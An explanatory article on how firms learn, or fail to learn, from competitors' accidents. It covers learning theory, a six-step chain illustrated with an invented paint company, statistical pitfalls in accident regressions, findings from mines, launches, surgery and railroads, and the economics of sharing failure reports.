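# How firms learn, or fail to learn, from their competitors' failures

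## What it means to learn from another firm's failure

When a firm has an accident, its competitors can use what happened to prevent one of their own, or they can decide that it has nothing to do with them. Researchers call learning from another organization's experience vicarious learning, and they have looked for it among airlines, railways, mines, banks and hospitals. The subject is a branch of organizational learning, the study of how firms and public bodies change what they do in response to experience. Much of that field deals with a firm's own experience, meaning its operations, accidents and near misses.

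Where safety is at stake, it is useful to define vicarious learning strictly, as changing one's own practice because of what happened to another organization. Many researchers use looser definitions. *Ideology in Vicarious Learning Related Communication* (2020), a study of the retail industry, describes generating new knowledge "through observing rather than experiencing", so knowing something new would be enough. Myers (2018), in *Coactive Vicarious Learning*, counts any widening of the range of responses a person could make, even if the person never makes them. The drawback of the strict definition is that it excludes engineers who study a rival's explosion, find that their own plant has no comparable equipment and change nothing, although they have done nothing wrong. Its advantage is that outsiders can check a change in practice, whereas almost any firm can claim to have learned a lesson.

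An accident is an unplanned event that causes serious harm or loss. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. An incident is any unplanned event worth reporting, from a near miss to an accident.

In *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a review of the research, Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018) reserve "failure" for bad outcomes and use "error" for a mistake in carrying out a task. A train driver who breaks the speed limit makes an error, and the crash that follows is a failure. Either can happen without the other. Dahlin and colleagues call it a spurious success when a nurse gives the wrong drug and the patient recovers anyway, and a spurious failure when surgeons operate faultlessly and the patient dies. Both make it harder for a firm to learn from a rival, because outsiders mostly see outcomes. The firm will probably never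 hear of a rival's spurious success, and after a spurious failure it will look for a mistake that nobody made.

### Own experience, imitation and compliance

A firm that has had an accident can examine the wreckage and logs and interview witnesses. It can also improve without much thought. Dahlin and colleagues distinguish learning by doing, which is mostly automatic, from analytical learning, in which people use information about a past event to redesign a routine. A firm can learn from a rival's accident only analytically, because someone has to read about it, think, and decide to do something differently.

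Copying a successful rival is also vicarious learning. A firm can adopt the rival's practice whole, even if it misjudges why the practice worked. But a rival's failure shows the firm, at best, something to avoid, and the firm still has to find an alternative.

Obeying a new rule is harder to tell apart from vicarious learning. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) borrows from epidemiology to describe three ways that practices spread. A single source can broadcast them, as when a government agency or a trade association issues rules. Organizations can pick them up from one another, through consultants or employees who change jobs. Or a small group, such as the experts in a field, can adopt them and then broadcast them to the rest. Suppose a regulator studies an explosion and orders every plant to fit a valve. The other plants then change their practice because of one plant's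 failure, but the people who fit the valves may never have heard of the explosion. Change that reaches firms through regulators, investigators, suppliers or associations is industry-level learning.

Accident figures alone cannot distinguish what a firm learns by studying its rivals from what the industry learns as a whole, because both should reduce accidents. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines between 1981 and 2011, treats the two kinds of learning as parallel processes and finds that bodies above the firm level were a major driver of improvement.

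### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Albert Bandura worked out the theory for individuals. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argued that people learn by watching others as well as from the rewards and punishments that follow their own actions. Seeing someone else suffer for an action can discourage the observer from doing the same. He pointed out that learning only from one's own actions would be laborious and dangerous, because some mistakes are fatal. No sensible person teaches children to swim, or adolescents to drive, by trial and error alone.

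Watching does not guarantee learning, however. According to Bandura, an observer must attend to what matters, remember it, be able to reproduce it, and have a reason to do so. Observers may fail to act on what they have seen because any one of these is missing. He illustrates the third with a child who has learned all the movements of driving by watching but is too short to work the controls.

Levitt and March shifted the question from people to organizations, which they argued learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". These routines include procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. People can apply the lesson in a routine without knowing its history. A new employee, for example, can follow a rule about ventilating a tank without knowing who died before the firm wrote it. Other organizations' experience matters in their theory because any one firm has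 too little of its own, especially of rare disasters. But Levitt and March warned that firms tend to overestimate how much experience a borrowed lesson is based on. If the experiences that firms pool are not independent, some of what a firm learns from others only repeats what it already believed.

Three years later, in *Organizational Learning*, Huber (1991) listed observing other organizations as one of five ways an organization acquires knowledge. The other four are inheriting it at founding, learning from its own experience, absorbing people or units that already have it, and searching for it deliberately. He judged that researchers had found out a good deal about learning from experience and relatively little about vicarious learning.

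*Fruits of Failure* (1999), by Anne Miner, Jay Kim, Ingo Holzinger and Pamela Haunschild, examines learning across whole industries. The researchers reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories, according to *Study: Businesses can benefit from failure* (2000), a summary from Miner's university, UW–Madison. Individual firms sometimes learned from another's failure, but the larger claim was that a failure that harms one firm can benefit its industry, which Miner calls population-level learning. An industry whose firms copy success grows uniform and becomes vulnerable when conditions change. Failure can prompt competitors to look for alternatives, which increases variety. The researchers also noted that learning can go wrong when firms disguise their failures or when competitors avoid a practice wrongly blamed for one. The summary deals with failed practices and businesses,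 and its argument for variety applies only partly to accidents, because an industry gains little from variety in safeguards when one plainly works best.

### Six links from a rival's accident to a lasting change

Bandura's observation that learning can break down in several places also applies to firms. Safety specialists usually describe the process in steps. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European safety and reliability association, lists reporting, analysis and corrective action among them, and cautions that the process is not as simple as people sometimes think. Researchers have focused more on analysis than on the other steps, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the European Union's workplace-safety agency. But much has to go right before a firm can begin to analyse a rival's failure.

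Marlow Paints, an invented company, mixes solvent-based paint in steel tanks. At a competitor's plant, solvent vapour in a similar tank catches fire and burns two workers. The cable that should have carried static electricity away from the tank had come loose, and the competitor had stopped its monthly cable inspections a year earlier to save money. Six things must happen before this fire can make Marlow permanently safer, and each can fail in a different way.

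1. Outsiders come to know of the failure. The competitor settles privately with the injured workers and tells the local newspaper about a small fire. Marlow has nothing to learn from.
2. The observing firm notices it. The competitor publishes a full account in a trade journal, and the journal sits under a pile of paper on the desk of Marlow's overworked safety manager.
3. The firm judges the failure relevant. The safety manager reads that the competitor's tanks were twenty years older than Marlow's and turns the page. Marlow's tanks have the same cables.
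4. The firm works out the causes. Marlow's engineers blame a loose cable, tighten every cable in the building and never ask who inspects them.
5. The firm changes its practice. The engineers do ask, and they recommend monthly inspections. The production manager agrees to start after the busy season, and the busy season does not end.
6. The change lasts. Inspections begin and find nothing for two years. The engineer who set them up retires, and her successor drops a chore that seems to have no purpose.

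The mistake at the fourth link is common. *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* contrasts "fix the pipe" with an inquiry into the policies that allowed the pipe to break, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, and reports that efforts to make the deeper inquiry routine have had limited success. Levitt and March would expect the loss at the sixth link when people leave without passing on the reason for a routine. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that accident rates can always rise again unless a firm builds the lesson into its equipment or its organizational routine. If the mixer had been unable to start until a sensor confirmed that the cable was connected, that safeguard would have remained after the engineer retired.

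If a firm got past each of the chain's six links four times out of five, and the links were independent, it would reach the end only about once in four attempts (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A firm could therefore be fairly good at every step and still fail to learn from most of its rivals' accidents. But stopping early is sometimes correct. If Marlow had made only water-based paint, with no solvent vapour to ignite, its safety manager would have been right to turn the page.

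### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Dahlin and colleagues define learning from failure as identifying a failure, analysing its causes, and finding and implementing a remedy. They use three conditions to explain why a step in the chain succeeds or fails, for individuals and groups as well as whole organizations.

Opportunity is having information about failures and the time to think about it. Motivation is the willingness to devote attention and money to preventing the next failure. Ability is the skill to turn the information into a different way of working. Researchers seldom measure an organization's ability directly and tend to infer it from whatever opportunity and motivation don't explain. In one study the review describes, 16 clinics adopted the same new method of heart surgery, and some improved faster than others with the same amount of practice. The researchers attributed the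 remaining difference to ability.

Laid against the six links, the conditions fall roughly as follows.

| Link | Main conditions | How they act |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders come to know of the failure | Opportunity | The observer needs information, which depends on the failing firm's own motivation to release it |
| The firm notices it | Opportunity, motivation | Staff need time to read, and managers decide how much attention to spend on outside events |
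| The firm judges it relevant | Motivation, ability | A finding of "not relevant" saves work; a sound judgement takes technical knowledge |
| The firm works out the causes | Ability, opportunity | Analysis takes skill, and it also takes detail that the public account may lack |
| The firm changes its practice | Motivation, ability | Change costs money and disturbs routines that people are used to |
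| The change lasts | Motivation, ability | Attention drifts back to profit unless equipment or routine holds the lesson in place |

Motivation appears in five of the six rows, and its effect on a firm watching a rival is hard to predict. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. A firm that believes a rival brought an accident on itself may look closely at what the rival did, which is how Dahlin and colleagues interpret a study in which heart surgeons learned from their colleagues' failures. But it may also conclude that competent firms have nothing to worry about.

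The review leaves open how the three conditions combine. Some theorists expect a three-way interaction, in which the effect of each condition depends on the level of the other two. Dahlin and colleagues think it equally possible that opportunity and motivation act together and affect results through ability. Most studies test only one or two of the conditions at a time, so they can't show which account is right. The answer matters in practice because publishing more accident reports will do little for an industry that lacks ability and motivation.

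### A lesson already paid for, or one that is easy to ignore

Theory supports two opposite expectations about what firms will do with a rival's accident. The hopeful one is that they will learn from it, since they get the information without the injuries. They also have more time to choose a remedy. A firm that has just had an accident is in a hurry and may settle for a poor remedy, according to OSHwiki, whereas a firm working from another's accident can compare several. The observer can gain even if the other firm knows no more than it does. In the computer simulations of *Vicarious learning without knowledge differentials*, learners gained from one another when none of them knew more at the outset, because observation made up for known weaknesses of learning by doing.

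Failure stories also hold people's attention. Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from others' failures*, ran two versions of a management training course with the same content. In the success version, an entrepreneur pays for market research, learns that students will not buy expensive coffee, opens in the city centre instead of near the university and prospers. In the failure version, she skips the research, opens near the university and has to close within months. Participants who heard the failure stories thought harder about them and applied more of the content to a later task than those who heard the success stories, especially if they already saw failures as a chance to learn. This is good evidence that people can learn from others' failures, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters supplied complete stories with the causes already worked out, and the participants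 had no business of their own to defend.

The gloomier expectation is based on the fact that real observers receive an incomplete, second-hand account. The people who wrote it may be facing lawsuits, and Levitt and March observe that disputes over liability make it harder to draw sound inferences from rare disasters. Even an honest document can leave out the reasoning. Myers recalls a library of past projects at the consulting firm Bain, meant to save consultants from having to contact the teams that had done the work; one partner said it offered "a picture of a cake without giving out the recipe". Readers can also easily dismiss an incomplete account by assuming that the missing details would show reassuring differences between the failed firm and their own.

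*Accident Investigation*, a chapter of the book *What Went Wrong?*, supports this view. It states that almost none of the accidents in the book need have occurred, because similar ones had happened before and someone had published accounts of them. This is a serious criticism of how industries learn, but it is based on a collection of accidents, which leaves out the firms that read the accounts and prevented a repetition.

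## Measuring whether firms learn from others' accidents

Researchers use statistics to look for accidents that firms prevented. If firms learn from one another, a firm should have fewer accidents after its competitors have had more. They have tested this prediction on railroads, coal mines, rocket launches, surgery, airlines (Haunschild and Sullivan) and banks (Kim and Miner).

These tests count accidents rather than changes in practice, so they can't distinguish among the six links between a rival's accident and a lasting change. If a test finds no effect, firms may never have heard of the accidents elsewhere, or they may have heard of them and dismissed them, perhaps correctly. If the number of accidents falls, something other than learning may be responsible.

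### The standard test

For each firm and each year, the researcher divides the number of accidents by the amount of work done, such as miles run or tonnes mined. A regression then relates this rate to what has happened before:

ln(rate) = firm effect + time effect + b₁ × own past accidents + b₂ × others' past accidents + controls

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as a railroad's mountainous route, and the time effect accounts for anything that changed for every firm at once. Controls account for characteristics that vary both between firms and from year to year, such as size. The regression estimates b₁ and b₂, and researchers interpret a negative b₂ as vicarious learning.

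Because the equation uses the logarithm of the rate, effects multiply. If b₂ is −0.02, one more accident elsewhere multiplies a firm's expected rate by about 0.98, and ten more multiply it by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. Ten more accidents elsewhere would therefore lower a railroad's expected rate from 5 accidents per million train-miles to about 4.1.

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, as with a rocket launch or a surgical operation, researchers usually model the odds of failure in the same way. A negative coefficient then means each past event lowers the odds by a certain proportion.

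### Others' accidents are the total minus one's own

The main weakness of the test is arithmetical. The accidents that other firms have had equal the industry's total minus the firm's own, so the two middle terms of the equation can be rewritten:

b₁ × own + b₂ × (total − own) = (b₁ − b₂) × own + b₂ × total

The industry total in any one year is the same for every firm, so a full set of year effects absorbs the last term. The regression can then estimate only the difference between b₁ and b₂.

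Suppose the true coefficients are −0.05 for a firm's own accidents and −0.02 for others' accidents. The regression recovers only the difference, −0.03. Coefficients of −0.03 and zero, which would mean that no firm learns from any other, would fit the data exactly as well because the year effects would make up the rest. Adding more years or firms to the data would not distinguish the two cases.

To estimate b₂, a researcher has to simplify the model or bring in more information. One could replace the year effects with a smooth trend, assuming that equipment and training improve steadily. A year in which other firms had unusually many accidents would then stand out from the trend. But a year in which the government passed a safety law would also stand out, and the researcher may mistake the law's effect for learning.

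Researchers can also use similarity weights, which set how much an accident at another firm counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as one of the firm's own). For a railroad that carries chemicals, a tank-car fire on another chemical line might count 0.8 and a collision on a commuter line 0.1. The weighted sum differs between firms in the same year, so year effects no longer absorb it. But researchers have to choose the weights. Similar firms also tend to buy from the same suppliers, so if a shared supplier introduced a safer tank car, the resulting drop in accidents would look like learning.

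Researchers can also compare firms with different exposure to the same accident. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) treats a disaster near a mine as a shock that raises the future cost of accidents there. Because any disaster is close to some mines and far from others, researchers can compare mines within the same year. This interpretation differs from that of most learning studies because a higher cost changes a manager's incentives but not necessarily her knowledge. If she improves the ventilation, the accident rate falls whether she did so because the disaster alarmed her, which is vicarious learning, or because inspectors were coming, which is industry-level learning.

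Better technology is an especially difficult confound, because a running count of past accidents can only rise, and accident rates in many industries have fallen for decades. If better brakes cut an industry's accident rate by 4% a year and other firms together have about 20 accidents a year, a regression with no control for time would put b₂ at about −0.002 per accident (ln 0.96 ÷ 20), even if no firm had learned from the others' accidents.

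Regression to the mean can produce the same illusion over shorter periods. A harsh winter causes more derailments than usual on every railroad. When the next winter is milder, each railroad has fewer derailments just after a year in which the others had many.

### Finding lessons in random numbers

Some apparent learning may come from the regression used to measure it. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so no learning was possible. They then ran a regression common in this research, which relates the chance of failure to the numbers of past successes and past failures. Each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, a statistically significant effect but an impossible one, since the true chance was only 1%. Across 1,000 random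 data sets, they found false effects far more often than the one time in twenty expected from a valid test.

For example, suppose a rocket company fails on its fifth and tenth launches. Over the first five launches, its count of past failures stays at zero while its count of past successes rises to four, and it fails when the success count is highest. The same pattern repeats over the next five. Because each stretch ends with a failure by definition, the regression makes past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. It also makes past failures appear to lower that risk, which seems to drop again after each one.

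A running total can also drift indefinitely without returning to an average, so the usual significance tests are not valid for a regression built on such totals.

Bennett and Snyder next applied the common regression to real records of US liver transplants. The results gave strong evidence that centres learned from past deaths, but the same regression produced an effect about twice as large on invented records with the same death rate. They then used a simpler test of whether patients did better when the previous transplant at the same centre had ended in death within a day. Across more than 111,000 transplants, patients did no better. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 70% higher, with a wide margin of error, and earlier deaths made no clear difference.

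The simpler test avoids the false positives, but it can detect only fast learning. Transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so the ten previous transplants Bennett and Snyder examined span roughly three months. A centre that investigated a death for half a year and then changed its procedures would appear to have learned nothing.

Bennett and Snyder name four published studies that use similar regressions, on railroads, rocket launches, heart surgeons and airlines. They do not claim to have refuted these studies, since extra controls may reduce the bias. The bias should also affect b₁ more than b₂, because a firm's past failures and its latest result belong to the same record, whereas other firms' failures do not. The long-run fall in accident rates is a greater worry for b₂. But when year effects let a researcher estimate only the difference between the two coefficients,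 an error in one also affects the other.

### Results from four industries

Baum and Dahlin studied railroads in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007). Peter Madsen studied coal mines in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). He and Vinit Desai then studied rocket launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). KC, Staats and Gino followed individual heart surgeons, not firms, in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013).

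| Study | Setting and period | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and Dahlin | US freight railroads, 1975–2001 | Class 1 railroads, the largest category | Accident cost per operating mile |
| Madsen | US coal mines, 1983–2006 | 20,864 mines, 938 fatal incidents | Likelihood of a fatal accident |
| Madsen and Desai | Orbital launches in nine countries, 1957–2004 | More than 4,600 launches, 426 failures | Whether the launch failed |
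| KC and colleagues | Heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, 1999–2009 | 71 surgeons, 6,516 operations | Whether the patient died in hospital |

The coal-mine study allows the most direct comparison between learning from one's own accidents and learning from others'. According to BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident lowered the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but at any mine in the country by only 2.5 to 3%. In the equation, b₁ is therefore about −1.9 and b₂ about −0.03, which gives a fatal accident at another mine a similarity weight of roughly 0.015. Some of those other mines presumably belonged to the same company rather than to rivals.

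Such a small weight can still matter because there are so many other mines. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, and 2.5 to 3% of 39 is about one. At face value, each fatal accident prevented roughly one more somewhere in the country for every year that the effect lasted. It prevented far fewer at the mine where it happened, because Madsen estimated that a given mine would have a fatal accident only once in 250 years. Removing 85% of that risk prevents about 0.003 accidents a year. On these figures, almost all of the safety benefit from a fatal accident comes from small improvements at thousands of other mines.

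That arithmetic is also a reason to doubt the estimate. If each of a year's 39 accidents cut the risk elsewhere by 2.5%, together they would cut it by nearly two-thirds (0.975³⁹ ≈ 0.37). Mine managers probably learned less from the thirty-ninth accident than from the first, but the equation assumes that they learned as much from each.

The 85% figure has a different problem, which is that repeat accidents are rare. If all mines ran the same risk, chance alone would produce only seven or eight repeats within two years of 938 fatal accidents, and an 85% cut would leave about one. The true expected number is higher because big mines run more risk than small ones, but the estimate probably still depends on a small number of events.

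Among the heart surgeons, their own failures had the opposite effect. KC and colleagues studied a new form of bypass surgery, performed on a beating heart, using records that begin soon after its introduction, when surgeons had the most to learn. Each death among a surgeon's own patients raised the odds of death for that surgeon's later patients by about 19%, and each success lowered them by 0.7%. Each death among the patients of other surgeons at the same hospital lowered the odds by about 3.5%, while other surgeons' successes had no detectable effect.

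The faults that Bennett and Snyder found make past failures look helpful, so they cannot easily explain the harm from a surgeon's own failures. But KC and colleagues could not rule out that some surgeons took on riskier patients over time in ways the records did not capture. They also found that the harm shrank as a surgeon's successes accumulated, and estimated that it would disappear after about 275 successful operations. Most of these surgeons performed far fewer operations than that, with an average of 92 each.

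The evidence that surgeons learned from colleagues is weaker. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% reduction in the odds to a very slight increase. KC and colleagues also did not know what the surgeons had seen or heard of one another's operations.

One of their additional checks is more relevant to learning between organizations than the main result is. They found no significant effect of deaths at other hospitals on a surgeon's results, and took this as a sign that field-wide changes in technology did not explain their findings. It could also mean that surgeons learned from colleagues at their own hospital but not from surgeons at other hospitals. However, the check would have had little chance of finding anything if it included a separate effect for each month, as the main regression did. Deaths among a surgeon's own patients, colleagues'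 patients and patients at other hospitals add up to the state total, and the monthly effects would absorb nearly all of that total.

To study when railroads learn from each other, Baum and Dahlin compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the performance it considers satisfactory. A railroad whose rate departed from that level benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Their explanation is that people near a target refine what they already do, while people far from it look elsewhere for ideas. If so, a railroad that is satisfied with its accident record is the least likely to study other railroads' accidents.

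A design like this partly avoids the arithmetical problem. Railroads in the same year differ in how far they are from their targets, so the combination of others' accidents and distance from target varies from firm to firm, and year effects do not absorb it. The design can show that some railroads learn more than others, but not how much any of them learns.

The railroad industry was also consolidating during this period. In the 15 years after Congress passed the Staggers Rail Act in 1980, most of the traffic and revenue became concentrated in a smaller group of big companies, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. When one railroad buys another, a researcher has to decide whether to count the acquired company's past accidents as the buyer's own experience or as another firm's.

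The launch study is mainly about how organizations responded to their own failures. Organizations that had failed were less likely to fail later than those that never had, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business' summary of the research. The common regression is biased in this direction, so this finding needs more caution than the surgeons' result.

Launch records also count near misses as successes, even when a near miss offers the same lesson as a failure. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation, but NASA investigated very little because the mission succeeded. The next year, similar foam damage destroyed Columbia and killed its seven astronauts, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

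The studies disagree about whether people and organizations learn from their own failures. Mines and launch organizations seem to have improved after theirs, while surgeons got worse. KC and colleagues read Baum and Dahlin's results as showing that railroads, too, learned more from success than from failure. They suggest that staff turnover might explain the difference. If a launch organization fires the manager responsible for a failure and the remaining managers learn from it, the organization improves even though the manager who failed did not. If railroad managers kept their jobs after accidents, their railroads might not improve at all. KC and colleagues call this speculation, and the accident data cannot confirm it.

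### How fast lessons fade

At the coal mines, the safety gains from a fatal accident began to fade after two years, and after about five the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the likelihood of a fatal one by 7%, but only for a year. Madsen told BYU he had expected people to remember a little longer.

Launch organizations seem to have retained lessons better. After a year, they still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success, according to strategy+business. At those rates, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in less than eight months. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they allowed that it might occur in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher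 finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

Staff turnover may explain why mines forget sooner. Madsen pointed out that 37% of mine employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about one in ten of those present at an accident would still work there five years later (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). Miners' lessons may also be unusually easy to lose. Madsen thought that a death reminds people to follow procedures they already have. A reminder doesn't last as long as a change in a rocket's design.

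Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* (2024) simulates this cycle. In the model, a serious error makes managers pay more attention to safety, and knowledge grows as long as attention exceeds it. Attention then fades, and once it falls below the level of knowledge, knowledge declines and errors become more likely. A safe firm in the model has few errors and so gains little knowledge from failure. The model contains no new data and cannot show that real firms behave this way. If they do, the safest firms have the most to gain from other firms' accidents, because they have few reminders of their own.

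In the coal data, the effect of a fatal accident on other mines followed a different course over time from its effect on the mine where it happened. Other mines were still less likely to have a fatal accident two years later, and the effect grew stronger after three or four years before tapering off. BYU's account attributes the later strengthening to tighter regulation. That is plausible, because governments take years to write rules, whereas a manager alarmed by news of an explosion will probably act within weeks. If regulation is the reason, much of what the coal study counts as learning from other mines reached managers through the government.

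### Who does the teaching

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to American freight railroads between 1975 and 2001 to examine how lessons reach a firm. They distinguish four pathways:

1. A firm analyses its own accidents.
2. It imitates what other firms did after theirs.
3. It adopts recommendations that an outside agency makes after investigating a particular accident.
4. A regulator intervenes after an outside agency has analysed the pattern of accidents across the whole system.

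After the fire at its competitor's plant, Marlow Paints could have imitated the competitor by copying its new inspection schedule without waiting for anyone's advice. It could also have adopted the cable sensor recommended in an investigator's report on the fire, or a regulator could have reviewed ten years of solvent fires and made sensors compulsory. Marlow might end up with the same sensor either way. Recommendations and regulations are forms of industry-level learning, and unlike imitation, they don't require a firm's staff to study the competitor directly.

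Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, and more from outside recommendations than from outside analyses. Recommendations and regulatory interventions also mediated the learning from others, meaning that part or all of the effect of others' accidents passed through them. When a researcher adds these recommendations and rules to a regression, b₂, the coefficient on others' accidents, moves toward zero because they already explain much of what those accidents predicted. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

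Their first result seems to contradict the coal study, in which a mine's own accident mattered far more than one elsewhere. The coal figures imply that mines learned little from each outside accident but had many more of them to learn from. If the same was true of railroads, the two results could be compatible. They could also differ because a large railroad has accidents every year, while a mine may never have a fatal one. A railroad may then learn less from each of its own accidents because they are familiar.

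Accident severity could confound the evidence for mediation, because serious accidents lead investigators to make more recommendations and also frighten managers. A railroad might change its practice on the day of the news, months before any recommendation, and the improvement could still appear in the regression as an effect of the recommendation. To rule that out, researchers would need to know when each railroad changed its procedures, and ideally why.

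In *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of airlines around the world, Madsen and Desai found that how quickly airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly the bodies overseeing them monitored them and how active those bodies were. If airlines had learned only by studying one another's accidents, stronger oversight should have made little difference. But countries with active aviation authorities may also have richer airlines and better-trained pilots, and a comparison between groups of airlines cannot easily separate the effects of these advantages from those of oversight.

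It is therefore hard to treat a negative b₂ as proof that firms learn from one another without help. The railroad and airline results both suggest that outside bodies are responsible for much of the learning, as does the timing of the coal results. A firm's own study of its rivals is still relevant, since someone at the firm has to carry out what those bodies recommend.

American railroads show how unreliable that help can be. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but the power to write regulations belongs to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). In 1978, early in the period that Dahlin and Baum studied, GAO's *Need for Improved Action on Railroad Safety Recommendations* found that in many cases the FRA had not answered the board's recommendations within the 90 days that the law required. The report also found that the FRA did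 not adequately check whether its staff had done what they had promised.

More recently, Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) described a recurring cycle in which railroads oppose a safety measure, the FRA fails to act, Congress gives way and another accident follows. The three large freight railroads in their story did not dispute the findings and said they were committed to safety. By a journalism centre's count, the FRA has acted on just five of 81 NTSB recommendations (*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations*, 2026). If the FRA was as slow in the years Dahlin and Baum examined, much of the learning they found must have come from railroads that adopted recommendations without being ordered to.

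Firms can take much longer to adopt expensive measures. The NTSB first recommended automatic train control in 1970, according to Progressive Railroading, a trade magazine, and put a version of it on its list of most-wanted improvements in 1990. Congress made the technology compulsory for certain freight and commuter railroads only after a commuter train and a freight train collided in Chatsworth, California, in 2008. Railroads could have installed it during those 38 years in response to other companies' collisions.

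## Why firms share or withhold accounts of their failures

A firm can learn little from a rival's accident unless someone explains what happened. The people best able to explain it usually work for the rival, and they have several reasons to keep quiet.

Liability is one reason firms withhold accounts of their failures. A competitor of Marlow Paints had stopped inspecting its cables to save money, and it avoided telling a court this by settling privately with the workers burned in a fire at its plant. A candid account would have helped those workers prove negligence, and it could help anyone hurt in a later fire there do the same.

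Firms may also withhold accounts of their failures for fear of losing customers. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives the example of Egghead.com, an online retailer that hackers broke into in 2000. Its customers reacted so badly that the episode contributed to its bankruptcy. Sharing in confidence reduces this risk but does not remove it. In January 2003 a software security company accused CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collects reports of security flaws, of leaking its reports to potential competitors, and stopped working with the centre. Separately, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted the details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product on a public mailing list.

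Protecting trade secrets is a third reason to withhold accounts of failures. A paint maker can hardly explain why its solvent caught fire without saying which solvent it uses and how. In drug development, the failure itself is worth keeping secret, because reporting that a compound does not work saves rivals the cost of finding out.

Competition law can also make it risky for rivals to share information about their failures. Trade associations have long collected members' cost and demand information, which firms can use to set more profitable prices and quantities, according to the economic research reviewed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003). An accident report could also help firms set prices. If a chemical company tells its competitors that an explosion will close a plant for six months, they know that supply will be short and can raise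 their prices. A report limited to causes and remedies avoids most of this problem, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer that engineers from competing firms never meet.

The law also weakens the industry associations that might organise the sharing. Barnett and King point out in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that in many industries, antitrust law (the American term for competition law) forbids associations from controlling and punishing their members. So an association can ask for accident reports, but it can do little to a member that sends none.

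### When sharing pays

The main commercial reason to share is reputation spillover, the harm that one firm's failure does to another firm's standing. If Marlow has a fire next year, newspapers may write about dangerous paint factories and insurers may raise premiums for every paint maker. The competitor would then wish it had helped Marlow prevent the fire. But the competitor could also gain customers who needed another supplier while Marlow rebuilt.

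A simple rule, which is an illustration and not an established result, puts these effects together. A firm should share its account if

p × (s − g) > c

where p is the fall in the rival's probability of an accident, s is the loss that the rival's accident would cause the sharing firm, g is the value of the customers it would gain from that accident, and c is the cost of disclosing.

Suppose a competitor's account of its own failure would cut Marlow's chance of a fire from 8% to 3%. A fire at Marlow would cost the competitor $100,000 but also bring it customers worth $20,000, and disclosure would cost it $2,000. The expected benefit of sharing is 0.05 × ($100,000 − $20,000) = $4,000, which exceeds the cost of disclosure, so the competitor shares. If the two firms sell to the same shops and the fire would instead bring the competitor customers worth $80,000, the expected benefit falls to 0.05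 × ($100,000 − $80,000) = $1,000, and it withholds the account. The competitor would break even if the customers it gained were worth $60,000.

The rule also depends on what the rival does with the account. If the competitor expects Marlow's safety manager to ignore the account, p might be 0.01, and sharing is worth 0.8 even when g is only 20. Firms that dismiss other firms' accidents therefore give those firms less reason to describe them.

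A published account can reach many rivals at a single cost. With ten firms like Marlow, sharing is worth 10 even when g is 80, if each firm's accident would have the same effects. But if g is larger than s, more readers make disclosure less attractive.

Firms and people are more likely to share accounts of their failures when doing so is less likely to harm them. De-identified reports, which leave out the names of people and firms, reduce this risk, as does immunity for pilots who report.

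The rule leaves out the people in Marlow's factory. If a fire there would do 1,000 worth of harm in total, sharing the account would prevent 50 worth of expected harm at a cost of 2. The competitor would still withhold it when g is 80, because most of that harm would fall on others. This is the basic argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### Two models of sharing security information

Economists modelled this problem more carefully in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form centres for sharing information about computer break-ins. The published models describe sharing between two firms, and their predictions about its effects differ.

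In the model by Gordon and colleagues, each firm decides how much to spend on protecting its data and passes on a fraction of what it learns. Firm 1 wants to minimise its expected loss plus its own spending:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, θ₂ is the fraction that firm 2 shares, P is the probability of a breach, and L is firm 1's loss if one occurs. Either firm's spending can make firm 1 safer, but firm 2's helps only to the extent that firm 2 shares.

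In one of the paper's examples, a firm's chance of a breach, P, is 1 ÷ ((x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)), where x₁ is its own spending, x₂ is the other firm's spending, and θ₂ is the proportion of what the other firm learns that it shares. If the loss from a breach, L, is 100 and neither firm shares, each spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If an association could make both firms share three-quarters of what they learn, each would spend only 4 and its chance of a breach would fall to 5%. Each firm's expected cost, including spending and losses from breaches, would fall from 19 to 9.

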